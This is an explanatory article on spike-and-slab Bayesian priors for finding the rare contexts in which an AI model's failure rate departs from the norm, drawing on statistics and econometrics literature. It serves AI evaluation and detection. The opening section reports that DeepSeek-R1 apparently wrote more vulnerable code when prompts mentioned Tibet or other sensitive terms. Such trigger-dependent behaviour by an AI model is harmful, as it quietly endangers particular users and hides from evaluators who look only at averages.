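# Spike-and-slab priors for finding the few contexts where an AI model behaves differently

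## Why an average score can hide a few unusual contexts

A spike-and-slab prior is a statistical assumption that most units in a large group share one value and a few have values of their own. Statisticians devised it for choosing which variables to include in a regression, and economists later applied it to panels of people. It may also help evaluators of AI models find the few kinds of user and request for which a model departs from its usual behavior. No published AI evaluation appears to use the method for this purpose, so the case for it rests on results from other fields and on arithmetic.

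An evaluation of this kind divides the model's work into contexts. A context is one prompt type, one kind of user or one deployment setting, and the evaluator tests the model several times in each. Each scored response is a run. A context's failure rate is the probability that a run shows the behaviour under test, such as writing insecure code. The contexts that share the common failure rate form the core, and a context with a different rate is a deviator.

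The security company CrowdStrike found a plausible case in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model. According to CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, the model wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt contained no politically sensitive words. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the figure rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. According to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*, the test covered 50 coding tasks and 121 configurations of trigger words, with five runs of each prompt, for a total of 30,250 runs. If only the Tibetan configuration had shifted, the average over all 121 would have risen from 19% to 19.07%. CrowdStrike was looking for such effects, and it also found them for other terms, including Falun Gong and Uyghurs. An evaluator who saw only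 the average and did not already suspect these effects would have had little reason to look for them.

Averages can also hide a model's strengths. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton point out in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2024) that an image model with a poor overall rank can place first when certain tasks are given more weight.

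### Eight contexts in four hundred

Suppose an evaluator tests a model in 400 contexts, with 50 runs in each. In 392 of them, the model fails 2% of the time. The other eight are deviators, so the deviation share (the prior probability that a context is a deviator) is also 2%. To keep the first calculations simple, all eight have the same failure rate of 20%. In a more realistic version, their rates follow a Beta(1,4) distribution, which ranges from 0 to 1 and also has a mean of 20%, but allows for both mild and extreme deviators.

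The overall failure rate is then

(392 × 2% + 8 × 20%) / 400 = 2.36%.

A tenfold increase in eight contexts raises the average failure rate only from 2% to 2.36%. Over 20,000 runs, the number of expected failures rises from 400 to 472. The eight contexts account for 80 of those 472, so 2% of the contexts produce 17% of the failures. The increase in the average is more than three standard errors at this sample size, so an evaluator who knew in advance that the core rate was exactly 2% could tell that something was off. But nobody knows the core rate in advance, and a model that failed 2.36% of the time in every context would produce the same expected total.

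### One rate, 400 rates, or partial pooling

The simplest way to analyze the 400 results is to assume that every context has the same rate, which statisticians call complete pooling. The resulting estimate is precise, with a standard error of about a tenth of a percentage point. It is nearly right for the 392 core contexts, but it is off by more than 17 percentage points for each of the deviators.

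The evaluator can instead compute 400 separate rates, each from that context's own 50 runs. The deviators now stand out, but so do some core contexts, because the rates are noisy. For a core context, the standard error is about two percentage points, as large as the rate itself. About 143 core contexts will show no failures and look safe, and about seven will show four or more by chance, an observed rate of at least 8%. Nearly all the deviators will also show four or more failures, so a list of contexts that did would have about fifteen entries, close to half of them wrong. A higher cutoff would remove most of the false entries but lose some deviators, and choosing it well requires some idea of how many deviators there are.

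Partial pooling lies between the two, estimating each context's rate from both its own runs and those of the other contexts. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what one believes about a context's rate before seeing its runs. The prior is usually a normal distribution, or bell curve, whose centre and width the evaluator estimates from all 400 contexts. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the context's own runs to give the posterior, which describes what one should believe about the rate after seeing them. The posterior mean falls between the context's observed rate and the overall mean, and this movement toward the overall mean is called shrinkage.

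How far the estimate moves depends on two variances. In the simplest case, which the textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* derives,

estimate = M + B × (observed rate − M), with B = A / (A + S).

Here M is the overall mean, A is the variance of the true rates across contexts, and S is the variance that chance adds to an observed rate. If the true rates hardly differ, B is close to zero and every estimate is close to M, but if they differ enormously, B is close to one and each estimate stays close to its observed rate. A case study for Stan, a programming language for Bayesian models, describes complete pooling as the case where the population variance is zero and separate rates as the case where it is infinite.

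In the example, the true rates have a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points across contexts, and with 50 runs per context, each observed rate has an error of about 2.1 points. That gives B = 0.59. The table shows the result of each of the three treatments for contexts with zero, four and ten failures, along with each treatment's expected squared error over all 400 contexts.

| Treatment | 0 failures in 50 | 4 failures in 50 | 10 failures in 50 | Total squared error (separate rates = 1) |
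|---|---|---|---|---|
| One common rate | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 1.42 |
| 400 separate rates | 0% | 8% | 20% | 1 |
| Partial pooling | 1.0% | 5.7% | 12.7% | 0.59 |

Partial pooling has by far the smallest total error. The calculation is not fully realistic, because a normal distribution with this mean and spread would put about a sixth of all contexts at failure rates below zero. Analysts usually apply the normal distribution to the log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value. This changes the numbers, but partial pooling still pulls the estimates toward the average.

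All of this assumes that the contexts are exchangeable, meaning that relabelling them would not change our beliefs about them before we see data. Medical statisticians make the same assumption when they test one treatment on several subtypes of a disease. As R-universe's *Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Binary Responses* explains, they let good results in one subtype raise their expectations for the others.

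### HiBayES

AI evaluators already use partial pooling, and the most developed example is *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. *HiBayES* starts from the observation that evaluation data are nested. A model answers the same item several times, items belong to subdomains, and subdomains belong to domains such as coding or reasoning. Evaluators also often test several models on the same set. Part of the motive is cost, because a single task can use hundreds of dollars in tokens, which forces evaluators to work with small samples, according to the institute's plain-language summary, also titled *HiBayES*.

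In its basic form the statistical model has three lines:

correct answers in domain j ~ Binomial(n_j, p_j)

log(p_j / (1 − p_j)) = d_j

d_j ~ Normal(μ, σ)

The first line treats the n_j answers in a domain as independent trials with success probability p_j. The second converts that probability to log-odds. The third draws the domain effects from one normal distribution with mean μ and spread σ, and this shared distribution produces the pooling. Further levels repeat the third line, with subdomain effects varying around their domain's effect.

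The illustrative priors that Luettgau and colleagues use for μ and σ suit accuracy scores in the middle of the range much better than a search for rare failures. The overall mean, μ, has a normal prior with centre 0 and standard deviation 1 on the log-odds scale, which puts about 95% of its probability on success rates between 12% and 88%. A failure rate of 2% is nearly four standard deviations from the centre. The spreads, σ, have half-normal priors (the positive half of a bell curve), with scales between 0.1 and 1 depending on the level and the example. Around a failure rate of 2%, a spread of 0.1 covers only the range from 1.8% to 2.2%, while a deviator at 20% is 2.5 log-odds units away. Users can change these settings, and plentiful data will override them.

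For each level, the framework gives a posterior mean and a 95% highest posterior density interval, the narrowest range that holds 95% of the posterior probability. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, the posterior mean was 47% on 1,257 coding items (interval 44% to 49%) and 84% on 6,768 reasoning items (83% to 85%). Pooling made almost no difference here, since ordinary 95% intervals from the raw counts are nearly the same. It is more useful when each unit has few runs, as is normal in a test spread over hundreds of contexts.

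A second example in the paper is closer to the problem of deviators. The institute's researchers ran each model ten times on each of the 165 tasks in GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, and on most tasks a model either passed every time or failed every time. A binomial model with normally distributed effects fits such data badly because it assumes that success rates cluster around a single peak. Luettgau and colleagues got better predictions from a beta-binomial model, in which each task has its own success probability drawn from a beta distribution. A beta distribution can pile up at 0% and 100%, but it can have at most one peak between them, so the beta-binomial model does not handle a narrow cluster at 2% with a few contexts far above it.

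Other recent work makes similar choices. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, gives normal distributions to the effects of questions and of clusters of questions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory tasks, compared statistical models that estimate separate effects for its five tasks with models that partially pool them. It chose a partially pooled model because that model predicted held-out data best. *Statistical Models*, the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for the HiBayES software, lists two-level and three-level hierarchical models, all with normal group effects. It lists no spike-and-slab model, but users can write their own.

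### What the normal distribution does to the exceptional case

The weakness of this approach has been known for fifty years from a baseball example. *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) used shrinkage to predict how 18 players would bat over the rest of the 1970 season, based on their averages after 45 at-bats each. The total squared error was 28% of the error from using each player's own average as the prediction. But the best batter on the list, Roberto Clemente, had hit .400, and the method predicted .294 for him. He hit .346 over the rest of the season.

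The Stan case study reanalyzes the data with other priors. Its estimate for Clemente is .27 with complete pooling, .40 with separate estimation, .32 with a beta prior, and .29 with a normal prior on the log odds, the kind that HiBayES uses. High scores still need shrinking. Jay Johnstone had three fewer hits than Clemente at the same point and batted .222 from then on, so even the shrunken prediction of .280 was too high for him.

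Because one player is weak evidence, *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* adds a simulation with ten true values, nine of them between about −0.8 and 1.9 and the tenth at 4. Over 1,000 repetitions, shrinkage lowered the total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13 and improved the estimates of the first nine values, but the squared error for the tenth nearly doubled, from 1.08 to 2.04. The chapter also describes a way to limit this problem by preventing any estimate from moving more than one standard error away from its own data. This limit would have put Clemente at .334 and given up about a tenth of the overall gain from shrinkage. However, it protects all extreme scores equally and does not help identify which ones are real.

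Pericchi and Perez (2026), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, trace the problem to the formula for shrinkage under a normal prior, which moves every unit toward the mean by the same proportion of its distance, whether or not the unit is exceptional. A wider prior does not fix this, because it weakens the pull on every unit equally and brings back the noise that pooling was meant to remove. They recommend priors with heavier tails, which give extreme values more probability and so pull them less toward the mean.

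In the 400 contexts too, partial pooling cuts the average squared error for a core context to about a third of what separate estimation gives, but doubles it for a deviator. The eight deviators account for 98% of the variance in the true rates, but a single normal prior assumes the same spread for all 400 contexts. The estimate for a core context with four unlucky failures therefore keeps 59% of its distance from the mean, and so does the estimate for a deviator with ten failures. An evaluator would want the first estimate to fall almost to 2% and the second to stay near 20%, which requires a prior with one component for the core and another for the deviators.

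## How the prior separates the core from the deviators

A spike-and-slab prior combines a spike, which puts a context exactly at the core value, with a slab, which is a wide distribution that the deviators' values come from. In *Bayesian Estimation of Panel Models under Potentially Sparse Heterogeneity*, Moon, Schorfheide and Zhang (2023) adapted the prior to panels, which are data sets that follow many people or firms over time, and used it to study workers' earnings. The terms "core group" and "deviator" come from their paper. They begin with the simpler case of one measurement per unit, and the same mathematics applies to contexts.

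Let y be a context's observed distance from the core value, in standard errors. With a core failure rate of 2% and 50 runs, the standard error is 1.98 percentage points, so a context with four failures (8%) has y = 3.03. This scale fits rare failures only roughly. A core context will show four or more failures about 1.8% of the time, whereas a normally distributed measurement exceeds 3.03 only about 0.1% of the time. Pass/fail results therefore need their own version of the prior, but the normal version shows the mechanism with less algebra. For now, suppose also that the evaluator knows the core value. The model is then

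y = δ + noise, with noise ~ Normal(0, 1)

δ = 0 with probability 1 − q

δ ~ Normal(0, v) with probability q.

Here δ is the context's true deviation from the core, q is the deviation share and v is the variance of the slab. If q is 0, every context belongs to the core and the model reduces to complete pooling. If q is 1, the model becomes ordinary partial pooling with a normal prior.

### From a measurement to a probability

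For a core context, y consists of noise alone and follows a Normal(0, 1) distribution. For a deviator, y is the sum of a true deviation with variance v and noise with variance 1, so it follows a Normal(0, 1 + v) distribution. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a context is a deviator are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of these two densities at the observed y. The ratio is

(1 + v)^(−1/2) × exp(−y² / (2(1 + v))) / exp(−y² / 2),

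and combining the two exponentials gives

odds of deviation = q/(1 − q) × (1 + v)^(−1/2) × exp(v y² / (2(1 + v))).

The term q/(1 − q) is the prior odds. If 5% of contexts are deviators, it is 1 to 19.

The term (1 + v)^(−1/2) lowers the odds that a context is a deviator, and it lowers them more when the slab is wider. A wide slab spreads deviators over a large range, so any particular result near the core has a low density under it. With v = 9, deviators typically lie about three standard errors from the core, and the term divides the odds by about 3.2.

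Only the exponential depends on the data. Its exponent contains the square of y, so it grows quickly. With v = 9, it is 6 at y = 2, 57 at y = 3 and 1,339 at y = 4.

With q = 0.05 and v = 9, the deviation probability is 0.09 at y = 2, 0.49 at y = 3 and 0.96 at y = 4. A result exactly at the core value lowers the probability from 5% to 1.6%, since core contexts produce such results more often than deviators do. The evidence favours deviation once y exceeds about 1.6, but y must reach about 3 to overcome the prior odds of 1 to 19.

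The deviation share matters a great deal in the middle of this range. At y = 3, the deviation probability is 0.27 if q is 0.02 and 0.95 if q is 0.5. An evaluator can estimate q and v from all the contexts together, which lets the results in one context affect the verdict on another.

A slab centred on the core value also implies that many deviators are mild. With v = 9, only about a third of them would produce a measurement large enough to reach a deviation probability of one half. An evaluator who expects larger or one-sided deviations can change the slab. Moon and colleagues point out that its mean can differ from zero, and Geweke (1994) shows in *Variable Selection and Model Comparison in Regression* how to impose sign constraints. If deviators can only fail more often than the core, all of the slab's probability falls on one side, and the deviation probability at y = 3 rises from 0.49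 to 0.66.

### The difference from a single normal prior

The spike-and-slab prior has an overall variance of q × v = 0.45 in this example. A single normal prior with the same variance would keep 0.45/1.45, or 31%, of every measurement's distance from the core (using the earlier shrinkage formula with S = 1). Under the spike-and-slab prior, the estimate is zero if the context is core and v/(1 + v) = 90% of y if it is a deviator. The posterior mean weights these two values by their probabilities, so it equals the deviation probability times 0.9y.

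| Measurement y | Deviation probability | Estimate, single normal prior | Spike-and-slab posterior mean | Spike-and-slab posterior median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 1.32 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 1.24 | 3.45 | 3.55 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 1.55 | 4.50 | 4.50 |

The single normal prior shrinks a measurement of 4 to an estimate of 1.24, while the spike-and-slab prior shrinks it only to about 3.4. For a measurement of 1, the spike-and-slab estimate is much closer to zero than the estimate from the normal prior. Partial pooling with one normal distribution could not shrink the small measurements among the 400 contexts this strongly while keeping the large ones mostly intact.

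The posterior mean is exactly zero only when y is zero. Even a measurement of 1 leaves some chance that the context is a deviator, which pulls the mean slightly away from zero. The median is the value with half the probability on either side, so it is exactly zero when more than half of the posterior probability sits at zero. In this example, the median stays at zero until y reaches about 3.02 and then climbs steeply, to about 2.1 at y = 3.2. An evaluator who reports medians therefore gets a list of contexts whose estimated deviation is exactly zero and a short list of exceptions.

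For a borderline case, reporting the deviation probability and the estimate that applies if the context is a deviator would be more informative than reporting the posterior mean or median. At y = 3, the posterior puts 51% of its probability exactly at zero and spreads the other 49% around 2.7. The mean of 1.32 lies between these two possibilities, and the median of 0 leaves out the possibility that the context deviates.

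Johnstone and Silverman (2004) compared the posterior median and posterior mean in *Needles and straw in haystacks*, using simulated sets of 1,000 values with noise of variance 1. Their slab had heavier tails than a normal distribution, and they estimated q from the data. In one test, five of the true values were 7 and the rest were zero. The total squared error averaged 8 for the median and 11 for the mean. The expected error would be 1,000 for the raw measurements and about 197 for a single normal prior with the right variance.

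The advantage nearly vanished when the five values were 3 instead of 7. The median then had an error of 36 and the mean 34, compared with 45 for estimating zero for all 1,000 values. A few deviators only three standard errors from the core are hard to recover even with a suitable prior.

### When the slab is too wide or too narrow

The evaluator has to choose or estimate the width of the slab, and a very narrow or very wide slab makes deviators harder to find. In the next table, q stays at 0.05 and only v changes.

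| Slab variance v | Deviation probability at y = 4 | Posterior mean at y = 4 | y needed for a probability of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 8.1 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.34 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 0.96 | 3.45 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 3.70 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.61 | 2.44 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 4.4 |

If the slab is very narrow, deviators have almost the same distribution of measurements as core contexts, so a measurement of 4 is nearly as unlikely for a deviator as for a core context. A narrow slab also pulls the estimate for a context classified as a deviator toward the core. With v = 1, the estimate is only half as far from the core as the measurement.

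A very wide slab can also hide deviators. As v grows, the exponential term levels off at exp(y²/2), but (1 + v)^(−1/2) keeps falling toward zero. So for any given measurement, a wide enough slab will make the context look like part of the core. This is called the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. An evaluator who picks an enormous variance to stay neutral about how large the deviations are may therefore miss them.

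Raising v from 9 to 100 hardly changes the result at y = 4, while lowering v from 9 to 1 makes the result much worse, so it is safer to make the slab too wide than too narrow. Still, the possible failure rates limit how wide the slab should be. With 50 runs and a core rate of 2%, a context that fails every time is only about 49 standard errors above the core. A slab with a variance of 10,000 has a standard deviation of 100 and would put most of its probability on impossible failure rates.

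### Exact spikes and narrow spikes

The name comes from a 1988 paper by Toby Mitchell and John Beauchamp on choosing variables for a regression. There, each unit is the coefficient of one variable, and the core value is zero, which means the variable has no effect. As Scipione (1994) explains in *Bayesian Statistical Variable Selection*, their prior combined a point mass at zero with a slab that was uniform between two limits. Mitchell and Beauchamp treated the ratio of the spike's height to the slab's height as a tuning parameter. They suggested plotting the probability that each variable's coefficient is zero against this ratio, to see which conclusions depend on it.

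A uniform slab barely shrinks values well inside its limits, but it rules out everything beyond them. If its variance were 9, the limits would be at 5.2 standard errors. A context with ten failures in 50 runs, an observed rate of 20%, would then have an estimated failure rate of at most about 12%.

In 1993 Edward George and Robert McCulloch replaced both parts with normal distributions, a very narrow one for the spike and a wide one for the slab. They did this partly to make computation easier. With p candidate variables there are 2^p possible subsets, too many to check when p is large, so they used a Gibbs sampler, which explores the posterior by drawing one unknown at a time. This sampler gets stuck with an exact spike, which allows only the value zero. Once a coefficient is drawn as exactly zero, it can only be labeled as part of the spike, and that label keeps it at zero on the next draw.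 Geweke kept the exact spike, combined it with a normal slab, and avoided this problem by drawing each coefficient together with its label. Moon and colleagues use this form of the prior.

Evaluators of separate contexts mostly avoid this problem. Once q and v are fixed, the odds for each context depend only on its own measurement, so 400 contexts require 400 short calculations instead of a search through 2^400 combinations. It returns if the statistical model includes effects that span several contexts, such as those of a language or a topic.

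A second argument for a narrow spike also applies to AI evaluation. George and McCulloch (1997) observe in *Approaches for Bayesian Variable Selection* that with enough data, an exact spike will lead to the inclusion of any nonzero coefficient, however small. Suppose a context has a true failure rate of 2.5% and the core rate is 2%. The two rates would be indistinguishable with 50 runs. With 20,000 runs, the difference is about five standard errors, and a model with an exact spike would almost certainly classify the context as a deviator, which would be correct but perhaps of no interest.

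Their remedy is to choose a threshold of practical significance, d, and set the spike's variance v₀ so that the two densities cross exactly there:

ln(v/v₀) / (1/v₀ − 1/v) = d².

Deviations smaller than the threshold d are more likely under the spike, and larger ones under the slab. With a slab variance of 9 and a threshold of one standard error (about two percentage points with 50 runs), the spike's variance v₀ is 0.28. Compared with a spike fixed at exactly zero, this wider spike lowers the deviation probability from 0.49 to 0.29 at y = 3, and from 0.96 to 0.81 at y = 4. George and McCulloch advise against making the slab's variance more than 10,000 times the spike's, because the sampler can become very slow.

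The choice between a narrow spike and an exact one seems to matter less than the size of the deviations. In *Comparing Spike and Slab Priors for Bayesian Variable Selection*, Malsiner-Walli and Wagner (2018) tested two priors with narrow spikes and three with exact spikes. They simulated 100 data sets, each with 40 observations and nine variables: three with strong effects, three with weak effects and three with none. When the variables were independent, all five priors gave every strong effect an inclusion probability above one half in all 100 data sets. Each weak effect exceeded one half in only 23 to 38 data sets, and each variable with no effect did so in 8 to 26. The strong effects were about 13 standard errors from zero and the weak ones about 1.3, so no choice of spike could have made the weak ones much easier to detect. The priors that included weak effects more often also included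 more variables with no effect.

### Slabs with heavier tails

When v = 9, a normal slab reduces a deviator's estimated distance from the core by 10%, even when the deviator is unmistakable, so the reduction grows without limit as the measurement grows. Johnstone and Silverman therefore exclude normal slabs from their theory and require tails at least as heavy as those of the Laplace distribution, whose density falls off exponentially on both sides of a sharp peak. A Laplace slab with a variance of 9 reduces a large measurement by at most about half a standard error. With a Cauchy slab, which has still heavier tails, the reduction approaches zero as the measurement grows.

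The calculation of the odds barely changes. Castillo and Roquain (2018), in *On spike and slab empirical Bayes multiple testing*, give a formula that works for any slab:

deviation probability = q g(y) / (q g(y) + (1 − q) φ(y)).

Here φ is the standard normal density, which describes measurements from core contexts, and g is the density of measurements from deviators, obtained by adding the noise to effects drawn from the slab. Error guarantees have been proved for flags based on Laplace and Cauchy slabs.

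A slab with heavier tails can do worse. In the simulations by Johnstone and Silverman, the Laplace slab usually did slightly better than the heavier-tailed Cauchy slab. With fifty true values of 3 among the 1,000, the total error was 214 for the Laplace slab and 271 for the Cauchy. A normal slab also does limited harm when the quantity of interest is a failure rate. In the example with 50 runs and v = 9, a context that failed in every run would still get an estimated failure rate of about 90%.

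### The spike-and-slab lasso and the horseshoe

Two newer priors were designed mainly for regressions with very many variables. The lasso, a regression method, penalizes the absolute size of every coefficient. It sets small coefficients to exactly zero, but it also pulls large ones toward zero because the same penalty applies to all. In Bayesian terms, it finds the most probable coefficients under a Laplace prior.

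The spike-and-slab lasso uses a sharply peaked Laplace distribution for the spike and a flat one for the slab. Bai, Ročková and George (2020) explain in *Spike-and-Slab Meets LASSO* that the penalty on each coefficient is a weighted average of a heavy and a light penalty, with weights that depend on how likely the coefficient is to come from the slab. If the penalties are 20 and 1 and q is 0.05, a coefficient near zero faces a penalty of almost 20, while a coefficient of 0.5 faces about 1.5. If the two penalties are equal, the method reduces to the ordinary lasso, and if the spike penalty is infinite, the spike sits exactly at zero. The most probable value of a coefficient can be exactly zero, so the method selects variables without a probability cutoff. This is less of an advantage for an evaluator, because a single best estimate doesn't show how close a context came to being classified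 the other way.

The horseshoe prior replaces the two groups with a continuous range of scales. *The horseshoe estimator for sparse signals* (Carvalho, Polson and Scott, 2010) gives every unit a normal prior with its own scale, drawn from a half-Cauchy distribution (the positive half of a Cauchy). Most of the scales are modest, but a few can be enormous. The name comes from the shape of the prior density of the shrinkage factor κ, the fraction by which a measurement is pulled toward zero. In the standard case, this density is U-shaped, with peaks at 0 (no shrinkage) and 1 (complete shrinkage), and only a third of the probability lies between 1/4 and 3/4.

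Piironen and Vehtari (2017) use the same factor to compare the two priors in *Sparsity information and regularization in the horseshoe and other shrinkage priors*. Under a spike-and-slab prior with an exact spike and a normal slab, κ is either 1, for core units, or 1/(1 + v), for deviators, which is 0.1 when v = 9. The horseshoe replaces these two values with a continuous range that favours the extremes. In place of q, it has a global scale shared by all the units, which pulls most of them close to zero when it is small. Carvalho and colleagues found that the horseshoe's estimates were quite close to those from a prior with an exact spike.

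The horseshoe leaves very large values almost unshrunk, which helps when the measurements are precise but can cause problems when they are not. Piironen and Vehtari give the example of a logistic regression in which the data put no upper limit on a coefficient. Pass/fail tests can produce the same problem. Many core contexts have no failures in 50 runs, which puts no lower limit on the log odds of failure. The posterior mean of the log odds would not exist for these contexts under a prior with tails as heavy as the horseshoe's. Piironen and Vehtari's regularized horseshoe corrects this by behaving like a normal slab of limited width far from zero.

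The horseshoe's main drawback for flagging contexts is that it gives no deviation probability. Its prior is continuous, so the probability that a context sits exactly at the core value is zero both before and after the test. As a substitute, *Lasso Meets Horseshoe* (2017) describes selecting a unit when 1 − κ, the share of its measured deviation that the estimate keeps, exceeds 0.5. These shares are often close to the probabilities from a spike-and-slab prior, but *Robust Bayesian high-dimensional variable selection and inference with the horseshoe family* (2025) calls them only "pseudo-posterior" probabilities and warns that cutoffs mean different things for the two kinds of prior. A value of 0.9 means that the estimate keeps 90% of the measured deviation, not that the context has a 90% chance of being a deviator.

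## Estimating how many deviators there are

The deviation probabilities so far assumed we knew the deviation share q and the slab variance v. An evaluator will rarely know either in advance, but 400 contexts tested together contain information about both. Many measurements outside the range of ordinary noise suggest a high q, and measurements very far outside it suggest a large v.

### Learning q and v from all the contexts

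For fixed q and v, multiplying the densities of all the measurements gives the marginal likelihood, where φ and g are again the densities for core contexts and for deviators:

L(q, v) = product over contexts of [(1 − q) φ(y) + q g(y)].

A higher L means that q and v together fit the whole set of measurements better. For a given v, the best-fitting q equals the average of the deviation probabilities computed with that same q. A context with a deviation probability of 0.96 therefore adds 0.96 to the estimated number of deviators, and thirty contexts at 0.03 together add 0.9.

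The fraction q is hard to estimate because a few large deviations can look much like many small ones. The overall variance of the measurements is 1 + q × v, which depends only on the product of q and v. Suppose one set of 400 contexts has q = 0.05 and v = 9, or about 20 deviators, and another has q = 0.45 and v = 1, or about 180. The variance is 1.45 in both. About eight measurements in the first set would fall more than three standard errors from the core, compared with about seven in the second. The sets differ clearly only beyond four standard errors, where the first would have about four measurements and the second about one. The estimate of q can therefore depend on a handful of extreme contexts.

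Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021), in *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, found the same trade-off when they used a spike-and-slab prior to choose predictors in six economic data sets. When a higher share of nonzero coefficients was consistent with the data, it typically came with a smaller variance among those coefficients.

A Bayesian analysis adds a prior for q and v. Moon and colleagues use a uniform prior for q, which makes every number of deviators from 0 to 400 equally likely before the test. This prior has little influence when the deviators are easy to recognize, even though it gives a probability of only about 2% to there being eight or fewer, which may seem strange when looking for rare exceptions. If eight of the 400 contexts clearly deviate, the posterior mean of q is 9/402, or 2.2%. A prior with a mean of 2%, such as Beta(1,49), would give 2.0%. The choice of prior matters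 much more when the deviators are hard to recognize.

### One cycle of the Gibbs sampler

Moon and colleagues explore the possible values with a Gibbs sampler. In the simple case, each cycle has three steps.

1. The sampler computes every context's deviation probability from the current q and v, and labels the context a deviator with that probability. If q = 0.05 and v = 9, a context at y = 3 gets the label in about half the cycles. The sampler also draws a deviation for each labelled context.
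2. It draws a new q from a Beta(1 + k, 1 + N − k) distribution, where k is the number of labelled contexts. With 15 labels among 400 contexts, this distribution has a mean of 4.0%.
3. It draws a new v from an inverse gamma distribution, which allows only positive values. With one of the priors in the paper's simulations, the mean of this distribution is (4 + S)/(4 + k), where S is the sum of the squared deviations of the labelled contexts. If k is 15 and S is 150, the mean is 8.1.

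The next cycle starts with the new q and v. In the full version, the sampler also draws the core value and the noise variance, so the evaluator doesn't need to know the core failure rate in advance. Moon and colleagues ran 5,000 cycles for each simulated data set and discarded the first half, which might still reflect the starting values. A unit's deviation probability is the share of the remaining cycles in which it is labeled a deviator. This probability accounts for uncertainty about q and v, which a calculation using a single best estimate of each would ignore.

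In the third step's formula, the prior for v has the same effect as four extra deviators, each with a squared deviation of 1. With eight real deviators, the prior would supply a third of the weight, and with no labelled contexts it would determine v entirely. An evaluator who expects few deviators therefore has to choose this prior with some care and in the right units.

Even with 400 contexts, q remains uncertain. If q were 0.02 and the evaluator could see which contexts were deviators, the standard error of the estimate would be 0.7 percentage points. If the evaluator had only noisy measurements, with v = 9, the standard error would be about 1.3 points, even if the evaluator knew v and the core value exactly. Larger deviations would bring the standard error closer to 0.7.

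### A simulation with 500 units

To test the method, Moon and colleagues simulated 100 panels, each with 500 units observed over eight periods. A unit's value in each period depends on its own intercept, its value in the previous period and noise. The core intercept is 1 and the core autocorrelation, which measures how strongly one period carries over to the next, is 0.6. Deviators have a different value for one or both parameters.

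The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated intercepts when the slab variance for intercepts is 0.5. The homogeneous model treats every unit as core, and the fully heterogeneous model treats every unit as a deviator. The oracle benchmark is given the true core values, q, and v, but not which units deviate.

| True q | Spike-and-slab | Homogeneous | Fully heterogeneous | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
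| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.052 | 0.000 |
| 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.691 | 0.070 | 0.048 |
| 0.4 | 0.093 | 1.194 | 0.108 | 0.088 |
| 0.6 | 0.136 | 1.537 | 0.144 | 0.126 |
| 0.8 | 0.174 | 1.750 | 0.175 | 0.161 |
| 1 | 0.204 | 1.945 | 0.202 | 0.188 |

At q = 0.2, the spike-and-slab model's error is 29% lower than the fully heterogeneous model's and close to the oracle's. This advantage shrinks as q rises and is almost gone at q = 0.8. At both ends of the range, the spike-and-slab model does about as well as whichever simpler model is correct there, so not knowing q in advance adds little error.

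The homogeneous model's very large errors are a poor guide to what an AI evaluator would lose by assuming a single failure rate. With q = 0.2 and v = 0.5, ignoring the deviators' intercepts should add only about q × v = 0.1 to the error. The rest comes from a poor estimate of the common intercept, apparently because the model also assumes the same autocorrelation for every unit. A test with one failure rate per context has no autocorrelation, so the comparison with the fully heterogeneous model is more informative for it.

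These simulations also favour the method in one respect, because they draw the deviations from the same normal slab that the statistical model assumes. The method estimated the intercepts well but q less precisely. The paper plots the posterior of q for two simulated panels, one with a true value of 0.2 and the other 0.8. Each posterior peaked near the true value but left considerable uncertainty, despite the 500 units.

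In a second experiment, some units had noisier data than others. Moon and colleagues compared a spike-and-slab model that allows for unequal noise with one that assumes equal noise. At q = 0.2 and v = 0.5, assuming equal noise raised the error only from 0.051 to 0.053. The increase was larger when more units deviated, in their noise as well as in their other parameters. When all units deviated, assuming equal noise raised the error from 0.198 to 0.224, or from 0.049 to 0.070 with a slab variance of 0.05.

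Those figures measure the accuracy of the estimates. Misjudged noise could do more harm when an evaluator wants a list of deviators. For example, the runs in each context might be more alike than the evaluator assumes, making the true noise variance 1.5 instead of 1. The number of core contexts more than three standard errors from the core value would then rise from about one to about six, and the model would misclassify some of them as deviators.

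### Earnings in the United States

Moon and colleagues then applied the method to the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of American households. Labour economists disagree about whether workers' earnings grow with experience at a common rate or at individual rates. A spike-and-slab prior also allows for cases in between.

The main samples contain male heads of household with earnings records for 21 consecutive years. One ends in 1988 and has 82 people, and another ends in 1991 and has 88. The statistical model gives each person a starting level of earnings and a return to experience, which share one core-or-deviator label. It also gives each person an autocorrelation for lasting changes in income and two variances for income shocks, each with its own label.

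In the 1988 sample, 74 of the 82 people were in the core for the level and return to experience, but only 32 of the 88 people in the 1991 sample were. The core return in 1988 was 1.8% per year of experience. Some people had a return up to half a percentage point lower, and others up to 1.5 points higher.

The posterior for q is much less definite than the change from 90% of the sample to 36%, which looks large for two samples that share 18 of their 21 years. The median of q was 0.34 in 1988, with a 90% interval from 0.00 to 0.84, and 0.81 in 1991, with an interval from 0.53 to 1.00. The intervals overlap, so the data do not rule out the same deviation share in both samples.

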